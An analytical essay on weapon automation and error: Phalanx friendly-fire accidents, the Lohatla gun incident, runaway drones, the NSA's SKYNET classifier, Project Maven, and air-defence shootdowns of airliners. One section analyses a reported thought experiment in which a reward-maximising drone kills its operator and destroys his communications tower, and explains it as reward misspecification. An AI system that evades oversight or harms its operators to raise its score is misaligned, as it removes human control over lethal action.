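Phalanx carries its gun, radars and computer on one mount. The Navy first installed it in 1980, on the carrier Coral Sea, as a defense against anti-ship missiles that had got past a ship's other weapons. The U.S. Navy describes it as the only close-in weapon in service that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess its kills by itself. An older fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, also lists ceasing fire. In automatic mode the sequence is roughly this:

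1. A search radar sweeps the area around the ship, and the computer discards objects whose speed and course do not fit an attack.
2. A second radar locks on to an object that does fit and tracks it precisely.
3. The computer predicts where the object will be and fires when it comes within range.
4. The radar follows both the object and the stream of shells, and the computer corrects the aim until the two meet.
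5. The gun stops when the object no longer meets the criteria for a threat, and the search begins again.

No step in this sequence identifies an object as friendly or hostile. The versions in service in the 1980s and 1990s classified objects by their movement and did not query their transponders. Officers control the gun mainly in advance, by choosing when to switch on automatic mode and in which directions it may fire. Early versions fired 3,000 rounds a minute, so if an operator took two seconds to react, the gun would fire about 100 more rounds before it stopped.

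### Phalanx accidents, 1989 to 1996

On 11 October 1989, the amphibious ships El Paso and Iwo Jima were holding a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Projectiles from the El Paso's Phalanx gun killed the Iwo Jima's navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injured another sailor. According to the usual later account, the gun hit a target drone, then treated the falling wreck as a continuing threat and fired again while the Iwo Jima was in the line of fire. If so, the gun operated according to its rules, and the error was letting another ship get behind the target. The Navy's first statement did not include these details, and a list of selected naval accidents by the Naval History and Heritage Command omits the death.

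On 25 February 1991, the day of the Dhahran attack, American and British warships were shelling the Iraqi-occupied Kuwaiti island of Faylakah when an Iraqi battery on shore launched an anti-ship missile. A British destroyer shot the missile down. During the engagement the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective material that gives radars a false target. The frigate Jarrett, two to three miles away, had its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit the Missouri. One went through thin metal and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

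This account comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, which calls the burst a malfunction and gives no cause. The Pentagon was studying exposure to depleted uranium ammunition, not the gun's behavior. The number of hits is an estimate by the Missouri's former executive officer. Chaff is meant to deceive radars, so Phalanx may have worked as designed. But a drifting cloud of chaff should be much too slow to be mistaken for a missile, which is some reason to suspect a fault.

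According to the same study, uranium rounds from American tanks hit 21 American armored vehicles during the ground war, mostly because crews mistook them for Iraqi ones in darkness, rain or blowing sand. Soldiers aiming their own guns did far more damage to their own side than the one automatic gun did, though they also fired far more often.

In the third accident, a person gave the order to fire. On 4 June 1996, during an exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri fired its Phalanx at an American A-6 Intruder that was towing the practice target. The jet caught fire, its two crew members ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up within minutes. Mechanical failure was suspected at first, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Japan's inquiry instead blamed the gunnery officer and the captain. The Virginian-Pilot's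 *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996) reported that the officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position.

American officials said the tow cable kept the target 2.5 miles behind the jet, but a Japanese official said the distance was 100 meters. At 340 knots, the target would have passed about 25 seconds after the jet on the longer cable, enough time for a careful crew to let the jet go by. On the shorter cable, the gap would have been just over half a second, and the exercise would have been reckless however well everyone performed. The American figure is much easier to believe, and it fits the finding of human error. Once the order came, the gun tracked the jet as accurately as it would have tracked the target. Later versions have cameras, so an operator can see what the gun is aiming at.

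### Lohatla, 12 October 2007

The gun at Lohatla was an Oerlikon, a towed, Swiss-designed anti-aircraft weapon with two 35-millimeter barrels. According to Mining Weekly's *German group to upgrade SA air defence artillery*, South Africa bought 169 of them in 1963 and upgraded 48 to the Mark V version in 1990.

*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota 2007), the defense minister's statement to parliament, is the fullest public account. Eight guns stood in a row, 20 meters apart, to fire at ground targets up to two kilometers away. The battery was using live ammunition for the first time in the exercise. All eight guns were in "manual" mode, in which the crew sighted the gun and clamped the barrels in position. In the other mode, "electric", the barrels could move within safety boundaries set in advance on a computer.

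The gun at the right-hand end of the row stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells down the line of guns. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

The first newspaper reports made the gun sound much more out of control. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) said that a "computerised" gun swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells, emptying two 250-round magazines while an officer tried to stop it. But Lekota said a magazine held 137 rounds.

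Even the official figures for the length of the burst may be unreliable. Lekota's printed statement says it lasted less than a second, and Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that he said one-eighth of a second. Firing 15 to 20 shells in one-eighth of a second would require a single barrel to fire at least 7,200 rounds a minute, faster than a six-barrel Phalanx. At the Oerlikon's nominal rate of about 550 rounds a minute per barrel, one barrel would take about two seconds to fire that many shells. On any of these figures, the burst ended before anyone could have intervened.

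### The software theory and the broken pin

The idea of a software fault came mainly from Richard Young, an electronics engineer who ran a South African defense company. Young told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials in the mid-1990s, when his company was working on upgrades to the army's air defense artillery. The testers had put up two steel poles with a rope between them to stop the gun from swinging, but the gun knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon had warned against fully automatic control of the Mark V, and that South Africa, then under an arms embargo, had automated the guns without the company's help. He suspected failures in the software and a lack of safeguards. In the same article, the army's spokesman assumed the problem was mechanical.

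The claim became stronger as news outlets repeated it. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) asked in a subheading whether a software glitch was to blame. Young's secondhand remark had been about the gun's design, but Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) used it to report that the gun had been under fully automatic control on the day of the incident, which Lekota had denied in parliament two days earlier.

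A military board of inquiry under a retired general, Johan Jooste, concluded instead that the fault was mechanical. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports the findings as the minister presented them. On gun number 124, a break disconnected the lever that selects hand or motor operation from the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side. Inspectors then found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns. A technical committee of independent engineers and scientists learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not reported this to South Africa. The board recommended a redesign, and new tests before the army accepted the guns again. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the police also found a mechanical fault and no negligence.

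The mechanical explanation is much better supported. Investigators found a sheared pin in the gun and the same kind of damage in about a fifth of the other guns, while the software theory was based on memories of trials a decade earlier. The sheared pin alone cannot explain what happened, though, because guns with the same damage had apparently fired without incident. The break would explain how the gun came loose, but the published findings do not identify the force that turned it. Recoil is one possibility, since a single barrel firing on a twin mount pushes off-center.

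The question of negligence is less settled than the official finding suggests. After the board reported, Young argued that the gun could not have had end-stops, physical blocks that keep a gun within its permitted arc, because they would have stopped the swing whatever its cause. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition MP, raised a similar point about the gun's fixed safety pins in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*. The full report might answer both points, but a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, still had not released it, citing the sensitivity of the case. The army also had an interest in a finding that blamed a foreign manufacturer.

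In manual mode, the computerized boundaries at Lohatla did not apply, and the crews depended on a clamp and a gearbox instead. The incident is therefore a poor example of a computer firing on its operators.

### When an aircraft loses its link

Pilotless aircraft were dangerous to their own side before they carried computers. Lieutenant Joseph P. Kennedy Jr., the older brother of future president John F. Kennedy, died in August 1944 when a bomber full of explosives blew up before he could parachute out and leave it to fly by radio control. The Naval History and Heritage Command lists faulty wiring and stray signals from a nearby transmitter as possible causes. In May 1953, a target drone crashed into the American carrier Wright and killed three people.

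The best-known runaway of that period was a Hellcat, a wartime fighter that the US Navy had converted into a radio-controlled target. On 16 August 1956 it stopped responding after taking off from Point Mugu, California, and headed toward Los Angeles. The Air Force sent two F-89 interceptors. Their automatic fire control failed to launch the rockets, so the crews aimed by hand and fired all 208 without bringing the drone down. Nobody died, but the rockets started brush fires and damaged property around Palmdale. The Hellcat ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert, doing far less damage than the rockets had.

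Unlike the Hellcat, a modern military drone has instructions for what to do if it loses its signal. A pilot flies it by direct radio near the airfield and by satellite farther away. If the signal stops for longer than a set time, the autopilot switches to a stored plan, which is typically to climb to a safe altitude, fly to a chosen point, circle while trying to reconnect, and then return to base. Short interruptions are routine, and the plan usually works. It can fail if the software does not carry it out, or if the crew has not updated it as the mission moved and the stored route now crosses a mountain or a border.

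In September 2009 the crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper lost control of the drone during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The Air Force said the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, and a crewed aircraft brought it down over a remote northern area. According to fuller accounts, an F-15E fighter destroyed the Reaper's engine with a missile, and the drone's crew then regained the link and steered it into a mountain. The drone's failsafe, a stored flight plan, had evidently not turned it around.

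On 2 August 2010, operators in southern Maryland lost their link to a Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, during a test flight. The aircraft should have turned back to its airfield, but it flew 23 miles north and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before the operators reconnected through another control station about half an hour later. The Navy blamed a software problem and grounded its Fire Scouts.

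The US Air Force counts "Class A" mishaps, the most serious kind, per 100,000 flight hours. According to Air Force figures that The Washington Post published in 2014, the Predator drone had a rate of 13.7 in its first dozen years and 4.79 in the next five, which suggests that experience made it a good deal safer. The larger Reaper had a rate of 3.17 in those five years, compared with about 2 for the F-16 fighter. These rates include accidents from every cause, such as engine failures and bad landings, so they do not measure how often drones escape control.

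### Zagreb, Donetsk and the drone boats

On the night of 10 March 2022, two weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Tu-141 drone flew over Romania and Hungary, both NATO members, and crashed beside a student dormitory in Zagreb, Croatia. It damaged parked cars but injured nobody. The Tu-141, a Soviet reconnaissance jet, follows a route programmed before launch, so there was no pilot to notice that it had gone wrong. Croatian investigators found remains of an aerial bomb in the wreckage. Ukraine was the only country known to be flying Tu-141s, but Ukraine and Russia both denied that the drone was theirs. A navigation error is the most likely explanation, though neither government has confirmed it.

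Russia's S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealthy drone designed to fly alongside fighters, came down near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine on 5 October 2024. Videos show another jet shooting it down, and the Ukrainians recovered the wreckage. Most analysts think that its operators had lost control and that a Russian pilot destroyed it to keep Ukraine from capturing it. This is sensible, since Russia had little other reason to shoot down one of its few prototypes. But Russia has published no account, and analysts have inferred the loss of control from the shootdown.

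The US Navy had similar trouble at sea in 2025, as it tried to build a fleet of uncrewed boats quickly. Reuters reported in August, citing people familiar with the tests, that one boat had stalled off the California coast and that another had hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Some weeks earlier, a support boat was towing a drone boat when the drone's engines suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, and its captain went into the water but escaped serious injury. Reuters's sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boat's own systems and another company's autonomy software, a kind of fault that is hard to find by testing either product alone.

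None of these aircraft selected a person to attack. Claims that a drone has done so, especially the claim about the Kargu-2 in Libya, need a different kind of evidence.

### Colonel Hamilton's simulated drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, Hamilton described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. It earned points for destroying them, but a human operator sometimes told it not to attack. In Hamilton's account, the simulated drone killed the operator. After training penalized this, the drone destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to give it orders.

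The story spread worldwide within days. An Air Force spokeswoman denied that the service had run such a simulation and said that Colonel Hamilton's remarks had been taken out of context. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

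The thought experiment illustrates a real fault in machine learning called reward misspecification: the score that a program learns to maximize leaves out something its designers care about. Suppose that a program finds ten missile sites, earns 10 points for each one it destroys, and has an operator who forbids three of the attacks. Obeying is worth 70 points. Killing the operator and then destroying all ten sites is worth 100. In general, with *n* sites worth *r* points each, a forbidden share *v*, and a penalty *c* for removing the operator, disobedience scores higher whenever

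$$c < r\,n\,v$$

Here the right-hand side is 30, so a penalty of 50 makes killing the operator a losing strategy. Destroying the tower still earns the full 100, because the penalty applies only to killing the operator. Designers who forbid bad shortcuts one at a time can always miss another. A sounder rule would award points only for attacks the operator has approved, because an attack made without hearing from the operator would then earn nothing.

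Researchers have seen the same fault in harmless settings. In 2016 OpenAI described a program trained to play a boat-racing game. Its boat went in circles hitting bonus targets, while on fire and crashing into other boats, because this scored more points than finishing the race.

Hamilton's scenario would need more than a bad score, however. The simulation would have to include the operator and the tower as objects that the drone could destroy, and the program would have to try destroying them during training and get a higher score as a result. The scenario also requires a human on the loop, who can stop an attack but whose approval is not needed. Hamilton said the operator would say yes to an attack, which sounds like a human in the loop, but a program that needed approval would gain nothing by killing the only person who could give it.

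## Machine learning in American drone targeting, 2008 to 2019

From 2008 to 2019, people aimed and fired the weapons in American drone strikes. Before a strike, software influenced analysts' choices of which phones to monitor and which vehicles to watch. SKYNET, a National Security Agency (NSA) program, searched phone records for al-Qaeda couriers, and the Pentagon's Project Maven looked for people and vehicles in drone video.

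### Strikes on unidentified people

A signature strike targets people whose identities the attackers do not know, but whose behavior fits a pattern, or signature, that analysts associate with militants. Armed men driving toward the Afghan border might fit one. In a strike on a named person, by contrast, the attackers believe they know whom they are trying to kill. The CIA began using signature strikes widely in Pakistan in 2008, after President George W. Bush loosened its rules.

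A strike on a named person can go wrong if the attackers misidentify their target, but a signature strike can kill civilians even when analysts describe what they see accurately, because civilians also carry rifles and travel in groups. In January 2015, a CIA strike on a compound near the Afghan border killed two al-Qaeda hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Analysts had watched the compound for hundreds of hours without seeing any sign of the hostages. The White House admitted that the strike had not targeted any particular person.

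Signature strikes did not require machine learning, since analysts could look for patterns in video themselves. Phone records also mattered. Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, said in a 2014 debate, "We kill people based on metadata." Metadata are the records of a call, such as its time, place and participants, but not what was said. Hayden did not say that a computer chose the targets.

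### SKYNET and 55 million phones

In June 2012 NSA analysts described their work in top-secret slides titled *SKYNET Courier Detection via Machine Learning*. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the slides, and The Intercept published them in *SKYNET* in 2015. The analysts had the phone identities of a few couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders and wanted to find other people who used phones in similar ways. They searched about 55 million identities that had been seen in Pakistan and had stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan. They deliberately did not trace calls from known suspects, so a phone could get a high score without any contact with a known suspect.

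The program worked roughly as follows:

1. For each phone, the computer calculated about 80 features from the metadata. They covered matters such as travel, nights away from home, shared contacts, and changes of SIM card or handset.
2. A method called a random forest built many decision trees from examples of couriers and ordinary users. Each tree learned a series of yes-or-no questions from a random part of the data.
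3. The trees' combined votes gave every phone a score.
4. Analysts could set a threshold for flagging a phone.

With a threshold that missed half the known couriers, the false-alarm rate was 0.18 percent. It fell to 0.008 percent after the analysts added training examples from Anchory, an NSA database of intelligence reports. Applied to all 55 million phones, the two rates give

$$55{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0018 = 99{,}000$$

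$$55{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00008 = 4{,}400$$

These are phones rather than people, and one person may have several. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how many couriers there were, so the last two columns below use invented totals to show the effect of the base rate.

| False-alarm rate | Phones wrongly flagged | Flagged phones that are couriers', if 100 exist | Flagged phones that are couriers', if 1,000 exist |
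|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 1.1% | 10% |

Even with the lower rate and 1,000 couriers, nine of every ten flagged phones would belong to people who were not couriers. This makes the score useless as proof of guilt, though it could still help analysts decide where to look first. They would probably have started with the highest scores. Phones that the NSA was already monitoring were 46 times as common among the top 100 as they would have been in a random selection. The ranking was therefore somewhat informative, but it is unclear how well it identified couriers, because the NSA also monitored other people.

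### Ahmad Zaidan

One of the highest-scoring phones probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* notes that Zaidan was known for interviews with Osama bin Laden and the Taliban. A reporter who travels to meet militants and calls people who know them leaves phone records much like a courier's. The classifier may have detected the pattern correctly, but the metadata could not show why he made the trips.

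The analysts presented Zaidan as an example of what the program could find, apparently as a success. Their slide labeled him an Al Jazeera employee and a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan denied belonging to either group. The slide also listed a number for him from a government terrorism database, so the suspicion did not come from SKYNET alone. If the analysts counted people already under suspicion as correct answers, a mistake in the older records would have made the classifier look more accurate than it was.

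SPYSCAPE also claims that SKYNET created a "Kill List" with Zaidan on it. The slides do not support this, as they are about finding phones to monitor. No American strike on Zaidan is known.

### A test on seven phones

The NSA had only seven pairs of phone and SIM identities from known couriers for its main test. ZME Science reports that Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights data, warned that if the NSA had trained and tested the program on the same records, its estimate of accuracy was "ridiculously optimistic". A program tested on its training records can score well by memorizing them instead of learning a general pattern.

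Ball's warning was conditional, and a test described in the slides partly addresses it. The analysts held out each of the seven pairs in turn, trained the classifier on the other six, and checked whether it could find the held-out pair. This is a standard method when data is scarce. Leakage was still possible if two of the pairs belonged to the same person or to couriers who traveled together. The classifier could then have found the held-out pair by recognizing that person's or group's habits, which would be weak evidence that it could find couriers elsewhere.

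The small sample is a problem even without leakage. If the classifier found four of the seven, the share of all couriers it would find could be anywhere from 18 to 90 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The slides also give a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10. To get this number, an analyst divides 1 by each courier's place in the ranking and averages the results. Over seven tests, one courier in second place and another in fifth would be enough:

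$$\frac{1}{7}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{5}\right) = \frac{1}{10}$$

The other five could be thousands of places down the list.

*The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), an Ars Technica article by Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup, linked these weaknesses to the drone campaign. Its criticism of the statistics is much stronger than the claim in its title. No public evidence shows that a strike was ordered on a SKYNET score alone, and the article acknowledges that the slides do not show whether the program aided human judgment or replaced it. The timing also weakens the claim, because most American drone strikes in Pakistan took place before June 2012, when the analysts were still calling their results preliminary. A high score could have started an investigation that ended in a strike, but nobody has publicly traced a death to a SKYNET score.

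### Project Maven goes to Somalia

Project Maven began in April 2017 with the narrower task of picking out objects in drone footage, which people were struggling to keep up with. Its models learned from thousands of images in which people had marked and labeled each object. When a model recognized something similar in new video, it drew a box around the object on the analyst's screen.

Much of what is known about the early deployments comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg journalist Manson, who interviewed more than 200 people. The team sent its first models to Baledogle, an air base in Somalia, in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix (*Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, 2026) that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". A team member also knew a commander there.

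The models worked badly. They examined each frame of video separately, so the box marking an object would disappear in any frame where the model failed to recognize it. A model that recognized a truck in 80 percent of frames would lose it in about six of the 30 frames in a typical second of video. The flickering distracted analysts, and the software marked far too many objects. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, adds that the models labeled clouds as flying school buses.

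According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), the special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. They tried it again after the Maven team sent someone to help. During a live raid, a model then detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human analyst had seen. More than half of its detections were still wrong. Troops could reasonably want such a tool for their own protection anyway, because checking a false detection takes an analyst only a moment and a missed gunman can kill a soldier. It would be far less suitable as evidence that somebody was an enemy.

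Performance also depended on the landscape. The first models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10 percent, though it is unclear whether this measures false detections, missed objects or both. In Afghanistan in 2018, the software identified trees as people and rocks as buildings. Later models succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan but only 30 percent in the Philippines. People stood out less against the green jungle there than against dusty ground.

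Some evidence suggests that a good model could protect civilians. An analyst once stopped an imminent strike after noticing a shepherd walking into view. The analyst took 40 seconds to see the man. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This was a single test on a recording, and a box marked "person" would have helped only if the crew treated the person as a possible civilian.

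### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American troops raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a farm laborer, was on his way home from an olive press in a van with two friends. American aircraft attacked them about 300 meters from the compound. The friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

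Manson's book first made Maven's part in the attack public. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, retells Manson's account. In that account, most American sensors were pointed at the compound, and Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

The military did not mention Maven in its explanation. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days later that militants from outside the Islamic State had headed to the scene and that the van had "displayed hostile intent". Barakat told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2023), that the road through Barisha was the shortest way home and that the three men had not known about the raid. The Pentagon rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR's investigation but never released the results.

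Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which is more than the evidence shows. In Manson's account, the software detected a real vehicle, and people decided that it was a threat. If Barakat's account is true, that decision was the fatal mistake. A less capable detector might have missed the van and spared the three men. Even a correct detection can endanger civilians when troops are quick to see an unknown vehicle as hostile. Officials have admitted the attack, but the claim that Maven played a role in it depends on Manson's reporting.

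### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven's arrival in December 2017. The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) presents the analysis, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures. The deaths per strike below are calculated from those figures.

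| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from the rise in deaths per strike. The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could also be due to chance. With so few strikes, chance alone would produce a difference of about that size roughly one time in four.

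A tool that finds targets faster would be expected to increase strikes, but the rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Donald Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Before that, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. American strikes had already more than doubled in 2017 before Maven arrived that December.

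The dates make it hard to separate these causes. The "before" period includes about nine months under the looser rules, and the "after" period includes the time when the troops had disconnected Maven. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven's detections with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but data this coarse could hardly have shown a reduction either. The software company Palantir, which built the later Maven Smart System, replied to the investigation by calling Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Palantir was not involved in the first Somalia deployment, and its statement gave no figures.

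The death counts are also in dispute. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered many of the reports from before 2019. An archived version of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists a minimum of 91 deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007, fewer than the 104 in the new comparison, which covers only four years. The new figures may include strikes with weaker evidence of American involvement, or Airwars may have revised its records.

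As of February 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian deaths from more than a decade of attacks in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020). Amnesty International had found 14 in five strikes, The Nation's *Death From Above* reports.

A drone strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018 killed the two acknowledged victims, Luul Dahir Mohamed and her young daughter Mariam. Maven had reached Somalia four months earlier, but no public evidence connects it to the strike. According to an account of the Pentagon's investigation in Pulitzer Center (2023), analysts had watched people whose actions they did not understand, and the attackers did not realize that a woman and a child were in the truck. Investigators nevertheless found that the attackers had followed standard procedures.

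## Airliners and friendly aircraft shot down by air defenses since 2014

Since 2014, air defense missiles have brought down three airliners and several military aircraft of the shooter's own side or an ally. Crews can make this mistake because a sensor or computer gives them false information, or because they never receive information that would identify the aircraft. They can also fire on weak evidence at an airliner that officials should have kept out of the area. Several of these errors often occur together, and automation played little part in some of the best-known cases.

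| Date | Aircraft lost | Weapon | Deaths | Errors with the best support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2014 | Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 | Buk missile | 298 | Firing on an unidentified aircraft; open airspace |
| 17 September 2018 | Russian Il-20 | Syrian S-200 missile | 15 | No reliable way to identify an ally |
| 8 January 2020 | Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 | Iranian Tor-M1 missiles | 176 | Misaligned radar; failed communications; open airspace |
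| 26 August 2024 | Ukrainian F-16 | Patriot suspected | 1 | Unknown |
| 22 December 2024 | US Navy F/A-18F | SM-2 missile from USS Gettysburg | 0 | Faulty identification equipment; decision to fire |
| 25 December 2024 | Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 | Russian Pantsir missiles | 38 | Poor coordination; open airspace |
| 2 March 2026 | Three US F-15Es | Kuwaiti F/A-18 reported | 0 | Unknown |

### Malaysia Airlines Flight 17

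Flight 17, a Boeing 777 flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, broke up over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. The Dutch Safety Board's technical investigation concluded in 2015 that the warhead of a Buk missile had exploded just outside the cockpit. A criminal investigation by five countries traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade and the launch to a field in separatist territory. Russia denies this and has blamed Ukraine, but the missile fragments, intercepted calls and pictures of the launcher on the road fit the investigators' account far better.

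A Buk battery normally has a search radar, a command post and several launchers. The launcher in the pictures was apparently working alone. It could fire without the rest of the battery, but its own radar covered only part of the sky. Neither a Ukrainian bomber nor a Malaysian airliner would have answered its IFF query.

Investigators said in 2023 that they still did not know why the crew had fired. The crew most likely mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military aircraft, as a Dutch court also thought. Soon after the crash, a social media page linked to the separatists announced that an An-26, a military transport, had been shot down. But an An-26 cannot reach the airliner's altitude of 33,000 feet, and it flies at about half the speed. The airliner took about two minutes to cover 30 kilometers, roughly the missile's range, so a crew expecting an An-26 had some time to notice the difference.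 However, the crew could not have ruled out a Ukrainian fighter by altitude and speed.

There is no evidence of a false track or an automatic launch. The crew was tracking a real aircraft on radar but had too little information to identify it, and someone chose to fire.

Ukraine had also kept its eastern airspace open to airliners above 32,000 feet. It had closed the airspace below that height three days before the crash, and Flight 17 was flying 1,000 feet above the limit. The Dutch Safety Board counted 160 airline flights over eastern Ukraine on the day of the crash before the authorities closed the rest of the airspace. It concluded that Ukraine had had sufficient reason to close all of it earlier. With so much civilian traffic, an unidentified aircraft at Flight 17's altitude was very probably an airliner.

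### The Russian Il-20 off Syria

On the evening of 17 September 2018, Israeli F-16s bombed a target near Latakia, Syria. Syrian crews fired back, and an S-200 missile hit a reconnaissance plane, an Il-20 belonging to Syria's ally Russia, that was returning to a nearby Russian base. Both Russia and Israel said a Syrian missile had destroyed the plane.

Russia and Israel disagreed about why the Syrian S-200 missile hit the Russian Il-20. The S-200 is a 1960s Soviet design whose crew points a radar at a target, and the missile steers toward the reflected signal. Russia's defense ministry said that the Israeli jets had used the Il-20 as cover, and that the missile homed in on the larger plane because it reflected more of the signal. This could happen only if an Israeli jet and the Il-20 were close enough for one narrow beam to cover both. Israel replied that its jets were already back in Israeli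 airspace when the Syrians fired. In Russia's own timeline, the missile hit about 20 minutes after the bombs fell, which would have given the jets time to leave, though Russia said that one was still nearby. No independent body has published an analysis of the radar data.

Russia's response suggests a simpler cause for the loss of the Il-20. A week later, Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu promised Syria automated control systems that would let its air defenses identify all Russian aircraft. Syrian crews presumably could not do this reliably before, so the Il-20 may have been lost partly because the old system had too little automation.

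### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and expected a counterattack. A few hours later, a Tor-M1 belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) shot down a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran for Kyiv. The Tor-M1 is a short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one tracked vehicle. Iran denied responsibility for three days and then admitted it.

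The crew had recently moved the vehicle and had not properly realigned its radar. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization reported in July 2020 that this rotated the radar's directions by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport toward the northwest therefore seemed to be approaching Tehran from the southwest. Binnie (2020) noticed that the organization's map gave the airliner's false heading as 56 degrees and the report's text gave it as 52, both roughly northeast.

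This is the clearest machine error among these cases, although DW quotes Iran as saying that a "human error" in the alignment procedure started a "hazard chain". The radar was apparently working, but its computer had the wrong reference direction.

A wrong reference direction does not change an object's distance, speed or altitude, so the operator had other data that fitted a cruise missile badly. The airliner was climbing through about 8,000 feet at some 275 knots, while a typical cruise missile flies low and much faster. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of a 2021 report by a Canadian government forensic team, says that the misalignment would probably have skewed the operator's sense of direction consistently. Other airliners had taken off from the same airport that morning, so an attentive crew might have noticed that they all appeared to be going the wrong way.

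According to another chapter, *Operator Action #1*, the operator was supposed to contact a coordination center to verify the target and get permission to fire. Iran says the message did not get through and the operator fired without an answer. An IRGC general, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. That limit might help explain the first missile, but the operator fired the second about half a minute later, still without permission.

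An Iranian center that coordinated civilian and military flights could see civilian radar data and the details of Flight 752. This information would have saved the airliner, but Iran has not shown whether anyone passed it to the Tor crew. Iran's rules also made the military responsible for clearing departures that morning. World of Aviation reports that Iran raised its air defense alert at about 4 a.m. and that the military cleared Flight 752 at 6:10. AIN's *Iran says air defense system failings caused PS752 shootdown* (2020) also reports that the Air Defense Coordination Center had approved the departure. Another part of the air defense system shot the airliner down within minutes of takeoff.

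The Iranian civil investigators treated most military decisions as outside their remit. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the Canadian team's account, objects that Iran did not disclose what the operator did to tell a civilian aircraft from a threat, or how well the crew had trained. The team found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack. Iran's claim that the missile unit was misaligned is plausible, but Iran is the only source for it. Even if true, it better explains why the airliner looked suspicious than why the operator fired without approval or why the airport was open.

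### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

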